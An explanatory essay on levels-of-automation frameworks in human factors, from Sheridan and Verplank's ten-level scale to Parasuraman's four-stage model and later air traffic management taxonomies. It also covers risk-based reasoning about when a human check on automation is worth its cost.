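# Alternatives to a single scale of automation: levels set by stage, by function and by context

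## The ten-level scale and what it assumes

Automation means that a machine does, fully or partly, a job that a person used to do or could conceivably do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave this definition to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The definition covers both an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude and a radar display that labels each aircraft with its callsign but leaves every decision to the person watching it.

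The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defined automation more narrowly in its 2003 *Human Factors Design Standard*, as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. "Independently" seems to rule out partial help, and "formerly" rules out jobs that people could do but never did. The broader definition is more useful here because it allows automation to be partial, which raises the question of how much automation a given system has. That question mostly doesn't arise under the narrower definition. The usual answer is a level of automation, meaning how far a machine rather than a person carries out a function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

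### Person or machine

Function allocation, an older approach, assigns each job in a system to either a person or a machine. Research on it began with *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (1951), a report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report contains 11 statements comparing the abilities of people and machines, now known as the Fitts list. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at fast and forceful control, routine repetition, short-term storage, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

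Read literally, the Fitts list gives each job to whichever of human or machine does it better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) points out that the original report was more careful. It warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and it recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple theory that captures the main regularity, which is that machines take over what they do better. They also collect the complaints against it. One complaint, which leads directly to the idea of levels, is that a job should not have to belong strictly to one party when in many situations either could do it acceptably.

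### The ten levels

Most later writers cite the scale in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan and Verplank worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and their scale divides control between person and machine into ten levels. The table below paraphrases the later, standard version, which Cummings (2014) reprints in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* The right-hand column applies it to an imaginary tool for air traffic controllers, in a case where two aircraft are converging and the controller or the tool has to separate them.

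| Level | Who does what | The conflict tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The person does everything. | The controller works out a solution and radios it to the pilots. |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options. | The tool shows every turn, climb or descent that would separate the aircraft. |
| 3 | The computer shortens the list. | The tool shows three of them. |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option. | The tool recommends that the northbound aircraft descend. |
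| 5 | The computer acts if the person agrees. | The tool transmits the descent instruction once the controller accepts it. |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person objects in time. | The tool transmits the instruction after 20 seconds unless the controller cancels it. |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports. | The tool transmits at once and notifies the controller afterwards. |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports on request. | The controller learns of the instruction only by asking. |
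| 9 | The computer acts and reports at its own discretion. | The controller learns of it only if the tool's program calls for a notice. |
| 10 | The computer acts alone. | The tool separates the aircraft, and the controller has no part in it. |

Different steps on the scale change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the tool takes over more and more of the choosing. If the controller does not respond, both aircraft stay on course at level 5, but one descends at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the tool does the same thing to the aircraft, and only the information the controller receives changes. Cummings reads the scale as mainly about authority, meaning who makes the final decision, and much less about how person and computer work together.

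Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report covered much more than the ten levels, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who study teamwork between people and machines, have pointed out. Its 188 pages include the analysis of undersea tasks, sensors, programming languages for mechanical arms, human performance at the controls, and models of supervisory control, in which a person directs a partly autonomous machine. Research at the same MIT laboratory in those years also distinguished between sharing and trading a task. In sharing, the person and computer work on the task at the same time, and the computer can lighten the person's work or extend what the person can do. In trading, one hands the task over to the other, and a computer that receives it can replace the person or stand by as a backup. Most of this has no obvious place on the ten-level scale.

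Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Cummings, who spent more than a decade teaching engineers to consider the human operator early in a design, says that the levels are imperfect and that nobody intended them as rigid design criteria. But she credits them with giving engineers a way to picture the design space and a language for arguing about it.

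### Three assumptions of a single ladder

The ten levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks systems from less to more automated but does not measure how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since second place might be a tenth of a second behind first and third place a minute behind second. Level 8 is therefore not twice as automated as level 4, and a system with one part at level 2 and another at level 8 cannot be averaged to level 5.

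The ten-level table assumes little by itself, but using it to label whole systems assumes that one number describes a system, that any two systems can be ranked against each other, and that moving up a level changes only how much the machine does.

The first assumption fails for a radar tracker that combines the returns from several radars, discards the noise, works out each aircraft's position and speed, and draws the result on a screen. The tracker is at level 1 for decision-making because it suggests nothing to the controller, but it is close to the top of the scale for sensing because the controller might never see the raw returns. Rating it at level 1 hides nearly everything it does, level 8 suggests that it gives orders to aircraft, and a level in between describes neither its sensing nor its decision-making.

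The same problem arises when a system has several modes of operation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mostly about industrial process control, notes that a plant might run normally and shut down automatically while its operators handle start-up and abnormal conditions by hand. Anyone rating the plant with a single number would have to specify which of these modes it applied to.

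Ranking fails for a related reason. If sensing and deciding are rated separately and the two levels are written as a pair, the tracker might be (8, 1), provided the controller can see the raw returns on request. A second tool, which requires the controller to type in every aircraft's position but then picks an instruction, transmits it and reports, would be (1, 7). A third system at (8, 7) is clearly more automated than either, since it ranks at least as high as both on each count. But the first two can't be ranked against each other until someone decides how many levels of deciding a level of sensing is worth, and an ordinal scale doesn't specify that. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order, whereas a single scale has to rank every pair.

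The remaining assumption is that a step up changes only the amount of work the machine does. It seems the most natural of the three to mechanical designers, and it causes the most practical trouble. Parasuraman and colleagues reject it, arguing that automation changes what people do as well as taking some of it over. In the move from level 4 to level 5 or 6, the controller's job shifts from solving conflicts towards checking solutions, which can be harder. Bainbridge calls such checking an impossible task. She argues that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person cannot verify it in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the engineers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgment can be relied on.

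Experimental evidence also counts against the assumption that only the amount of machine work matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested people on a dynamic control task under different divisions of labour. Performance was significantly worse when person and system generated the options jointly than when either generated them alone. Any single scale places the joint arrangement between the all-human and all-machine ones, so under the assumption one would expect its performance to fall in between too. This is one result from one task, but one clear exception is enough to show that the assumption does not hold generally.

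### What automation changes for the operator

Researchers describe the effects on people with a handful of terms, and most of the arguments about levels turn on them.

Workload is the mental demand that a task places on the operator. Designers often introduce automation to reduce workload, but it doesn't always do so, and a lower workload is not always better. The FAA standard gives the example of an autopilot that a pilot can engage in cruise, when there is already little to do, and warns against automation that adds work during take-off and landing, when there is already too much. The timing of automation therefore matters as much as its level. Computer advice can also add work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer aiding made a system perform worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

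Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what the system and its surroundings are doing and will do next. It takes time to build, and Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift at the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller has no time to do this and acts on minimal information. But automation does not always lower awareness. In the dynamic control experiment, operators had higher situation awareness and lower workload when the system selected among the options, although overall performance improved only slightly. The effect of automation seems to depend a good deal on which part of the job the machine takes over.

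Complacency is insufficient monitoring of automation that is usually right. Bainbridge observes that operators will not monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a written log of the readings, but she notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Experiments on vigilance going back to 1950 also indicate that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so telling operators to try harder won't fix the whole problem.

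Skill loss is the decline of abilities that the operator no longer uses. Bainbridge gives the example of a process operator who has to move a plant's output to a new value. An experienced operator brings the output quickly and smoothly to the target in very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner, and will struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. The timing is also bad, because operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

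Bainbridge also worried about operators who would never acquire the skill in the first place, because the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators who would eventually retire. Cummings's reading of the Air France 447 crash of 2009 is close to this. Icing caused the sensors that measure airspeed to give false information, and in her account the pilots could not cope because they had never gained the knowledge or expertise that such uncertainty demands. (Hers is a brief account of a complicated accident, and it doesn't establish that automation was what kept them from gaining it.)

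An operator is out of the loop when they no longer take part in the minute-to-minute work of observing, deciding and acting. Most obviously, this happens when they have nothing to do. In Bainbridge's example, a controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault can hide it, so the operator sees no trend until the process is beyond control. The FAA standard describes how it can also happen when the automation demands too much attention. A crew member who is busy adjusting or monitoring an automated system stops following the operation itself, which becomes dangerous when something abnormal needs a quick response. A position on the scale would not distinguish these two cases, which need different remedies.

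Researchers and designers have proposed three alternatives to the single scale. Parasuraman and colleagues give a system a separate level for each of four stages of handling information: acquiring it, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A second approach sets a level for each function or task, so that an aircraft can hold its altitude automatically while the pilot controls the thrust by hand. The third lets levels vary during operation with the circumstances or the operator's state. Either the system changes the level (adaptive automation) or the operator does (adaptable automation).

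## Separate levels for four stages of information processing

A person takes in information, works out what it means, chooses what to do and does it. Parasuraman and colleagues based their model on this simple sequence and named a class of function that a machine could take over at each step: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation.

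The model keeps the ten-level scale only for the third stage, because the scale mostly concerns authority over decisions. The other three stages needed new descriptions, which Parasuraman and colleagues gave largely through examples from air traffic control and the cockpit.

### Acquiring and analysing information

Acquisition covers sensing and registering data, along with a first selection of what deserves attention. At a low level of automation, the machine moves the sensors. Civil air traffic control radars, for example, sweep the sky in a fixed pattern. A military radar can also lock on to a target once it has detected one.

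At a middle level, the machine also organises incoming information. It might list a controller's flights in order of priority, or highlight an aircraft's label on the radar screen to indicate a possible problem. Filtering is a more complex operation, in which the machine shows the operator only the items it selects.

Highlighting and filtering can use the same calculation. Suppose a controller has 20 aircraft on the screen and a program picks out three that might soon need attention. Highlighting leaves the other 17 on the screen, while filtering removes them. If the program has missed a fourth aircraft that is also heading for trouble, the controller might still notice it on the highlighted display but couldn't on the filtered one. This is why Parasuraman and colleagues treat the visibility of the raw data as an important difference between the two. Some filters let the operator bring hidden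 items back, but the operator needs a reason to suspect the filter. With highlighting, the controller may still overlook the other 17.

Analysis covers what a person would otherwise do in working memory, the small mental store that holds what someone is currently thinking about. At a low level, the machine extrapolates. A cockpit predictor display shows the projected course of a nearby aircraft, and a power plant trend display shows a process's current state and where it is heading.

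At a higher level, the machine integrates several variables into one value or picture. An integrated display might plot each reading from a plant along its own spoke and join the ends into a polygon. The operator sees a regular shape when the readings are normal and a lopsided one when a reading drifts, without comparing the numbers one by one. Another display, for airports with two converging runways, projects one aircraft's approach path onto the other's, which the controller would otherwise have to do mentally. Parasuraman and colleagues assign a still higher level to programs that summarise data for the user according to the context.

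Analysis does not include choosing an action. A predictor might show that two aircraft will pass within a mile of each other, but not which of them should turn.

### Selecting and carrying out an action

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish the third stage from the second on the grounds that a decision aid has to weigh outcomes against each other. A prediction of where an aircraft will be in five minutes is either right or wrong. A program's recommendation to descend also depends on assumptions about how much delay or fuel is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk, even if its designers never wrote them down.

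Two systems that keep aircraft from flying into the ground have quite different levels of automation at this stage. The ground proximity warning system recommends a single manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore, and Parasuraman and colleagues put it at level 4. Automatic ground collision avoidance, a system for combat aircraft, takes control if the pilot does not respond, and they put it at level 7. One could argue for level 6 instead, because a pilot who pulls up in time prevents the system from taking control, much as a controller can cancel an instruction before the tool transmits it.

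Action implementation is carrying out the action that a person or machine has chosen, and automating it typically replaces the operator's hand or voice. The level of automation depends on how much of the execution is manual. A photocopier's user can sort the pages by hand or let the machine sort, collate and staple them. In air traffic control, the standard example is the handoff, the transfer of an aircraft from one controller's sector to the next. The controller decides to transfer the aircraft and presses a single key, and the computer carries out the transfer. Execution is then almost fully automatic although the decision is fully human, a combination that the ten-level scale cannot record.

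Parasuraman and colleagues also describe the opposite combination, a missile defence system with relatively high automation of acquisition, analysis and decision selection, but with execution left to people. This example shows a problem with using the ten levels unchanged for the third stage. Read literally, levels 5 and above require the computer to act as well as choose, so a system at level 7 for decisions can't have manual execution. Designers can therefore vary decision selection and execution independently only up to level 4.

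### Profiles and partial order

An automation profile lists a system's four levels in the order of the stages. Suppose each stage has ten levels. A system with the profile (9, 8, 7, 7) is more automated than one with (8, 3, 2, 2) because it is higher at every stage. But neither (9, 9, 4, 1) nor (3, 2, 7, 8) ranks above the other, because each is higher at some stages and lower at others. The first might be a tool that gathers and interprets nearly everything, recommends one action and leaves a person to carry it out. The second might get its information mostly from a person, then choose and act by itself.

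The rule at work here is that profile *a* ranks at or below profile *b* when

a₁ ≤ b₁, a₂ ≤ b₂, a₃ ≤ b₃ and a₄ ≤ b₄.

This relation has three properties. Every profile ranks at or below itself. If two profiles each rank at or below the other, they are the same profile. And if *a* ranks at or below *b*, and *b* at or below *c*, then *a* ranks at or below *c*. These properties define a partial order. A single scale is a total order because it also ranks every pair, which profiles fail to do by a wide margin. If someone drew two different profiles at random from all the possible combinations of four ten-level scores, the chance that one would rank above the other is only about 18%. (Real systems are not random draws, so the true share might be a good deal higher.)

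Adding up the levels cannot settle which system is more automated, because the levels are ordinal and any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. With the original numbers, the first profile, (9, 9, 4, 1), sums to 23 and the second, (3, 2, 7, 8), sums to 20. If a designer thinks that the step from no help to some help is much bigger than the others, they might keep level 1 as 1 but relabel level 2 as 10, level 3 as 11, and so on up to level 10 as 18. The levels stay in the same order, but the first profile becomes (17, 17, 12, 1), which sums to 47, and the second becomes (11, 10, 15, 16), which sums to 52, so the ranking reverses even though neither system has changed.

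Weighted sums fail for the same reason, unless someone can justify both the weights and the spacing of the levels. A single ranking requires a further assumption, such as the one behind the idea of a degree of automation, that later stages count as more automation. Without such an assumption, neither of the two tools can be called more automated, though designers can still ask which one leaves the operator with less to decide or less to do by hand.

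### Earlier schemes with more than one scale

Victor Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, used more than one scale before Parasuraman and colleagues did. In 1989 he described automation along two dimensions, autonomy and intelligence. Autonomy had 12 levels, from no automation through various kinds of adviser and assistant to a fully autonomous system. Intelligence had seven, from raw data to a machine that predicts what the operator will do. Riley called each combination of the two an automation state, and there were 84. His scheme separates how much a machine may do by itself from how much it takes into account. A simple thermostat, for instance, has high autonomy and very little intelligence. But the scheme does not separate the stages of a task, so it would distinguish a system that automates sensing from one that automates execution only if their autonomy or intelligence also differed.

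A much closer precedent is the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the report of a panel that the FAA had asked to study automation for controllers. Wickens and Parasuraman were among the report's editors. The panel had already used a ten-level scale for decision and action selection. It now added a scale for information automation, which combined acquisition and analysis, and a scale for action implementation with only two levels, manual and automatic.

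Unlike the ten levels, the panel's information scale depends on which of six features a system has: filtering information, distributing it, transforming it, estimating confidence in it, checking its integrity, and supplying it flexibly when users ask. A system with all six has a high level of information automation. The panel's summary gives no rule for ranking a system that only filters against one that only checks integrity, and counting features would rank them equally without evidence that they are equal. So the problem of unrankable pairs appears even within one of the three scales. The 2000 model splits information automation into two stages and replaces the panel's manual-or-automatic choice for action with a range of levels.

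Endsley and Kaber published a rival scheme in 1999, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which also divides a task into four functions. The first, monitoring the displays, covers most of what Parasuraman and colleagues split into acquisition and analysis. The second and third, generating options and selecting one, both belong to the third stage of the 2000 model. The fourth, implementing the option, is much the same in both schemes. The person, the computer or both can perform each function, and Endsley and Kaber arranged ten of the possible combinations in a list.

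| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
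| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each row is in effect a profile. If "person" counts as lowest, "both" as higher and "computer" as highest, the list respects the partial order at all but three of its nine steps. From level 3 to level 4, the computer gains a share in generating options but loses sole charge of implementing them. From level 6 to level 7, it takes over generating but loses its share of selecting. From level 7 to level 8, it takes over selecting but has to share generating again. At these steps, the higher number reflects a judgment about which function matters more. The list also leaves out most of the possibilities, since three arrangements for each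 of four functions give 81 combinations. A short list made sense for Endsley and Kaber's purposes, because an experimenter can reasonably test ten conditions but could hardly test 81. However, although their scheme identifies four functions, it still describes each system with a single number, much as Sheridan and Verplank's scale does.

### A different scale for each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues did not specify how many levels each stage should have. They described points along the range from low to high automation, but gave no list of levels for information acquisition that someone could use to classify a real tool.

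Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg ran into this gap while working for SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. In *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, Save (2014) recalls that the lack of a specific taxonomy was one of the team's main challenges from the start. The ten-level scale was essentially about decisions, and he thought it had to be adapted significantly for the other stages, with a different number of levels in each. Save and Feuerberg presented the resulting Level of Automation Taxonomy in *Designing Human-Automation Interaction*, a paper in the 2012 conference volume *Human Factors*, edited by De Waard, Brookhuis and colleagues.

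The taxonomy has a column for each stage. Every column starts at level 0, where people work without tools. The next level covers simple aids such as pen and paper.

| Stage | Levels | What changes on the way up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information acquisition | A0 to A5 | The system starts to filter or highlight information. At first the user sets the criteria, then the designers set them but keep them visible, and finally the user cannot see them. |
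| Information analysis | B0 to B5 | The system compares and combines data on request, then raises alerts, and finally does all this by itself under rules that the designers set. |
| Decision and action selection | C0 to C6 | The system proposes options, then limits the person to its own options, then decides by itself and always reports (C4), reports on request (C5) or does not report (C6). |
| Action implementation | D0 to D8 | The system helps with single steps, then runs sequences that the person starts, then starts them itself, with less and less chance for the person to watch or interrupt. |

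The decision column fixes the flaw in the ten-level scale because execution has its own column, so at levels C4 to C6 the system decides but does not necessarily act. Save's best example is the traffic collision avoidance system, which tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Normally the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies it while the crew monitors and can take over. Save puts the decision at C4 in both cases. Only the execution level changes, from D2, where the system helps with single steps, to D6, where it starts and runs the sequence. On the ten-level scale, this change would look like a transfer of the decision from pilot to machine, although the machine chooses the manoeuvre in both cases.

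The ground proximity warning, like the collision advisory, recommends one manoeuvre that the pilot flies by hand. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues treat the warning as a suggestion, whereas Save treats the advisory as a decision. The difference seems to lie mostly in the rules for using the two systems. Airlines require pilots to follow a collision advisory unless doing so would itself be dangerous, so the pilot has little left to decide. If this explanation is right, a system's decision level depends on an airline's procedures as well as on the equipment, and a change in those procedures could raise or lower the level without any change to the software.

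The team developed the taxonomy from theory and from 26 examples, 17 of them for controllers or other ground staff and nine for the cockpit. According to *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2013), the team wanted tools that changed how people and machines interact, affected air traffic management, and were reasonably new. This excluded faster radar updates and automation that had been in service for more than ten years. The taxonomy fits the 26 examples partly because the team developed it from them, so the fit is weak evidence that it would suit older systems or other industries.

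Still, classifying the 26 examples by stage showed why it is misleading to regard aircraft automation as more advanced than air traffic control automation, as people sometimes do. The cockpit systems mostly automated action implementation, while the ground systems mostly automated acquisition and analysis. Controllers' radar displays are much more sophisticated than the traffic display in a cockpit, and autopilots and automatic brakes carry out actions for which controllers have no equivalent. This is a real case of (9, 9, 4, 1) against (3, 2, 7, 8). Save suggests that people think of replacing a human action as "real" automation, which would explain why the cockpit seems more advanced.

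When columns have different numbers of levels, the same number means different things in different columns. Level 5 is the top of the scale for acquisition, but D5 has three levels above it. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues at Airbus Defence and Space, 2024) therefore gives every stage the same six levels, from 0 for no support to 5 for fully automated, and each level has one general meaning across the stages. Its example is an arrival manager, a program that calculates the order and times at which aircraft should reach an airport. The basic version has the profile (3, 5, 2, 0). It gathers data under criteria that the controller can modify, analyses the data automatically and preselects advice, such as losing two minutes, which the controller approves and turns into spoken instructions. A more automated version, at (3, 5, 3, 4), acts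 on its choice unless the controller vetoes it in time, and itself transmits the arrival time to the aircraft. The two versions can be ranked because the second is not lower than the first at any stage.

Shared labels can also cause readers to misread a profile if they know only the general descriptions. Ruscio and colleagues describe level 5 in general as completely decoupled from the human, but the arrival manager's analysis gets a 5 even though the controller sees its results. The detailed definition concerns whether the controller can see or change the criteria behind the analysis.

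### Where the boundaries between stages blur

Parasuraman and colleagues conceded that the four-part division is almost certainly a gross simplification of how people process information. In most tasks the stages depend on each other and overlap in time, and people often work in cycles, where each action changes what they perceive next. The military radar also works in a cycle, because where it looks next depends on its analysis of the last echo. They meant the division as a structure that designers could use, not as a settled account of how the mind works.

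That defence is reasonable, but it makes the model's usefulness depend on whether designers can tell which stage a function belongs to. Ruscio and colleagues report that even experts have difficulty assigning levels and types in the existing frameworks, and that distinguishing sensation from perception can take specialist knowledge. They were introducing a competing framework and give no figures for how often raters disagree, so this is best read as the experience of one industrial team. However, in describing the arrival manager, they themselves assign the acquisition level A3 to "information analysis tasks", which may be only a slip but is an easy mistake to make.

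Combining data is harder to assign to a stage. Parasuraman and colleagues put integration in the analysis stage, where it marks a higher level, while Ruscio and colleagues include it in their levels for acquisition. Both choices are reasonable, since merging the echoes of two radars into one aircraft position resembles sensing, and merging pressure and temperature into one warning index resembles interpretation. But the two are similar enough that two raters could easily give the same display different profiles. Filtering has a similar problem, because a program can't discard irrelevant items without some analysis of what is relevant. The 1998 panel's single information scale avoided both problems, but it didn't distinguish sensors from predictors.

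A tool can also span several stages, and its profile then depends on how finely the rater divides it. Save classifies the arrival manager as a decision function, while Ruscio and colleagues give it a level at all four stages. The two classifications are compatible, but anyone comparing them needs to know that Save's covers the tool's main contribution and Ruscio's covers everything it does.

A more basic problem is that skilled actions are hard to divide into stages. A pilot correcting for a gust makes a learned movement and does not seem to analyse the situation and compare options first. An observer would struggle to say where perceiving ends and deciding begins. Ruscio and colleagues suggest refining the stages to distinguish such trained responses from rule-following and explicit reasoning. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying in 2018 to Kaber's call for finer-grained models of levels, argue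 that such models depend on data that researchers largely do not have. They also question whether it is practical to predict task performance from experimental data in any reasonably complex system.

These objections most weaken the line between acquisition and analysis, which published schemes draw in different places or not at all. The line between choosing an action and carrying it out withstands them better, at least for systems like the handoff and the collision advisory, where there is an identifiable moment after the choice is made and before anyone acts on it. A designer comparing the profiles of two systems should therefore trust differences in the third and fourth numbers more than differences in the first and second, unless the same person rated both systems under the same written rules.

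## Choosing a level for each stage

Designers have long had two simple rules for deciding what to automate. Under one, they automate every function that the technology can handle and leave the rest to people. Under the other, they automate a function only when a machine would cost less than an operator. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, objects that neither rule accounts for human characteristics, so operators may not be sure which jobs are theirs. The National Research Council panel likewise recommended that air traffic authorities not automate something just because a computer could do it.

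Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a procedure that starts from the operator instead.

### The procedure

1. Pick one of the four stages.
2. Propose a level of automation for it.
3. Work out what that level would do to the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and adjust the level if necessary.
4. Check the adjusted level against the reliability of the automation and the cost of wrong actions, and adjust it again if necessary.
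5. Repeat for the other stages.

Parasuraman and colleagues call the criteria in step 3 primary and those in step 4 secondary. "Secondary" seems to mean applied later, not less important, since poor reliability can rule out a level that would otherwise suit the operator.

Suppose a designer proposes level 6 for the decision stage of the air traffic conflict tool, so that the tool transmits its instruction unless the controller cancels it in time. Workload might fall because the controller no longer has to work out solutions, although each countdown adds a deadline in a busy period. Situation awareness might suffer, because people tend to notice changes less when they don't make them themselves. If the tool has been right 500 times in a row, the controller may let the countdown run without checking the instruction. Controllers who rarely solve conflicts will also probably get worse at it.

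The designer might therefore drop to level 4, where the tool only recommends an instruction, and reapply the four criteria. Workload goes back up, which might be acceptable in a quiet sector but not in a busy one.

The next factor in choosing a level is reliability. The collision avoidance system on airliners occasionally tells pilots to climb or descend when they don't need to. Inagaki puts its advisories at level 4 because pilots may disregard one if they are certain it is wrong. False advisories are a reason to leave pilots that option, but they have little time to use it because they are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

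Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate the outcome of the procedure with a hypothetical case. Suppose experiments or models indicate that people and the system perform better with level 4 automation than with manual operation, but that performance deteriorates above level 6. The designer would take 4 as the lower bound and 6 as the upper bound, then adjust them using the secondary criteria. Even this narrow range leaves the designer to decide whether the controller's silence counts as approval, which is arguably the most important question on the ten-level scale.

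Designers do not need to aim for the upper bound. If controllers can cope with level 6 but level 4 brings the same benefit, the procedure gives no reason to build level 6.

### Risk and the value of a human check

Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of an error as its probability multiplied by its cost. This allows at least a rough comparison between a suggestion that the operator must accept and automatic execution.

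The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the conflict tool picks a wrong instruction once in 200 cases, and a controller who has to accept each instruction catches 60% of the wrong ones. The time spent checking counts as a loss of 1 unit per instruction. If a wrong instruction causes a loss of 100 units, perhaps because an aircraft flies a slightly longer route, errors under automatic execution cause an average loss of 0.5 units per instruction. The human check reduces this to 0.2 units but adds 1 unit for checking, so the total is 1.2 and automatic execution has the lower loss. If a wrong instruction causes a loss of 10,000 units, the average loss per instruction is 50 units under automatic execution and 21 with the human check.

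In general, the check is worth having when

probability of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking.

With these numbers, the two sides are equal when a wrong instruction costs about 333 units.

Parasuraman and colleagues allow two exceptions to their caution about automating decisions, and both fit this inequality. The first is the low-risk decision, where the left side is small. Asking a controller to approve hundreds of trivial choices would add work and prevent very little harm. The second is the emergency that develops too fast for a person to respond. Here the burden of checking is very large because it includes the harm from acting too late. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for instance, inserts the control rods automatically when certain measurements cross their limits.

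Deciding what is too fast for a person requires a choice about which person. The National Research Council panel notes that the safety consequences of a failure depend on how far the available time exceeds the time people take to recover. It also warns that planning for the median response can lead to very different conclusions from planning for the slowest. If operators have 15 seconds and their median response is 8, a human response looks feasible, but if the slowest operators take 30 seconds it does not. (These figures are invented too.)

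The share of errors caught is the least reliable number in the example, because it probably depends on how good the tool is. Suppose engineers improve the tool until it makes one error in 5,000 instructions, and the controller, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 10% of them. Even if each error costs 10,000 units, the check saves only 0.2 units per instruction and costs 1. A designer who assumed that the controller would still catch 60% would estimate a saving of 1.2 units and wrongly keep the check.

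### Person or machine as the detector of failures

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method requires the prior probability of a failure, the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from correct ones.

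Let *p* be the probability of a failure, *m* the rate of missed failures and *f* the rate of false alarms, with the subscript *h* for the human and *a* for the automation. Let *M* be how much worse it is to miss a failure than to catch it, and *F* how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing. With these inputs, standard expected-value reasoning favours the automation when

p(mₕ − mₐ)M + (1 − p)(fₕ − fₐ)F > 0.

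The left part is the gain from the automation missing fewer failures, and the right part is the gain from it raising fewer false alarms. Either gain can be negative.

Suppose the person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while the machine misses 2% and raises a false alarm in 3%. A miss costs 100,000 units and a false alarm 1,000. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, the machine saves 8 units per case through fewer misses but loses about 20 through extra false alarms, so the person is the better choice. If one case in 100 is a failure, the machine saves 80 and still loses about 20, so the machine is better. The better choice changes at about one failure in 400 cases even though the error rates stay the same, which the Fitts list could not have shown because it compares only the abilities of people and machines.

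Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss some criteria other than expected value. A designer might, for example, prefer the option with the least bad worst case, which could make sense when the worst case is a collision and nobody knows its probability well.

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies a similar calculation to a real plant, where an alert indicates to the control room operator that a milk container is empty. The operator can start cleaning it or go and inspect it first. When there is an alert and the operator also believes the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels. Cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels, but this mistake is so unlikely that its expected cost is well under one shekel. The best strategy is to comply with every alert, even when the operator suspects it is false.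 The paper's objective measure of the operator's responsibility is therefore zero.

On the ten-level scale, this plant would be at level 4 or 5 for decisions, because nothing happens until the operator starts the cleaning. But an operator who follows the best strategy never affects the outcome, so a designer who kept the human check as a safeguard would get no protection from it.

### The recommendation for air traffic control

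Parasuraman and colleagues applied their procedure to future air traffic control and arrived at a different maximum level of automation for each stage, much as the National Research Council panel had done two years earlier.

They recommend high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided that the system proves reliable. The panel recommended the same and also wanted decision aids for controllers, with priority for tools that space aircraft properly before the final approach and make routes more efficient.

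For selecting decisions, they recommend high levels only where the risk is low. Otherwise the computer should at most suggest a preferred option (level 4). If several aircraft are near one that is climbing, for example, the tool could recommend a turn, but the controller would have to decide. The panel's version also mentions uncertainty, and it allows higher levels if the design prevents losses of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork, allows recovery from failures, and provides a way to resolve the conflict if aircraft do get too close. The panel does not say how a designer would show that a system meets these requirements.

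The highest suitable level of automation for the action stage depends on the level chosen for the decision stage. If designers automate risky decisions to a high level, Parasuraman and colleagues want the action stage to stay at a moderate level, so that a person still has some part in it. The panel goes further and advises manual or spoken execution even when the tool only suggests a single option. Designers therefore can't choose the levels for the four stages entirely independently.

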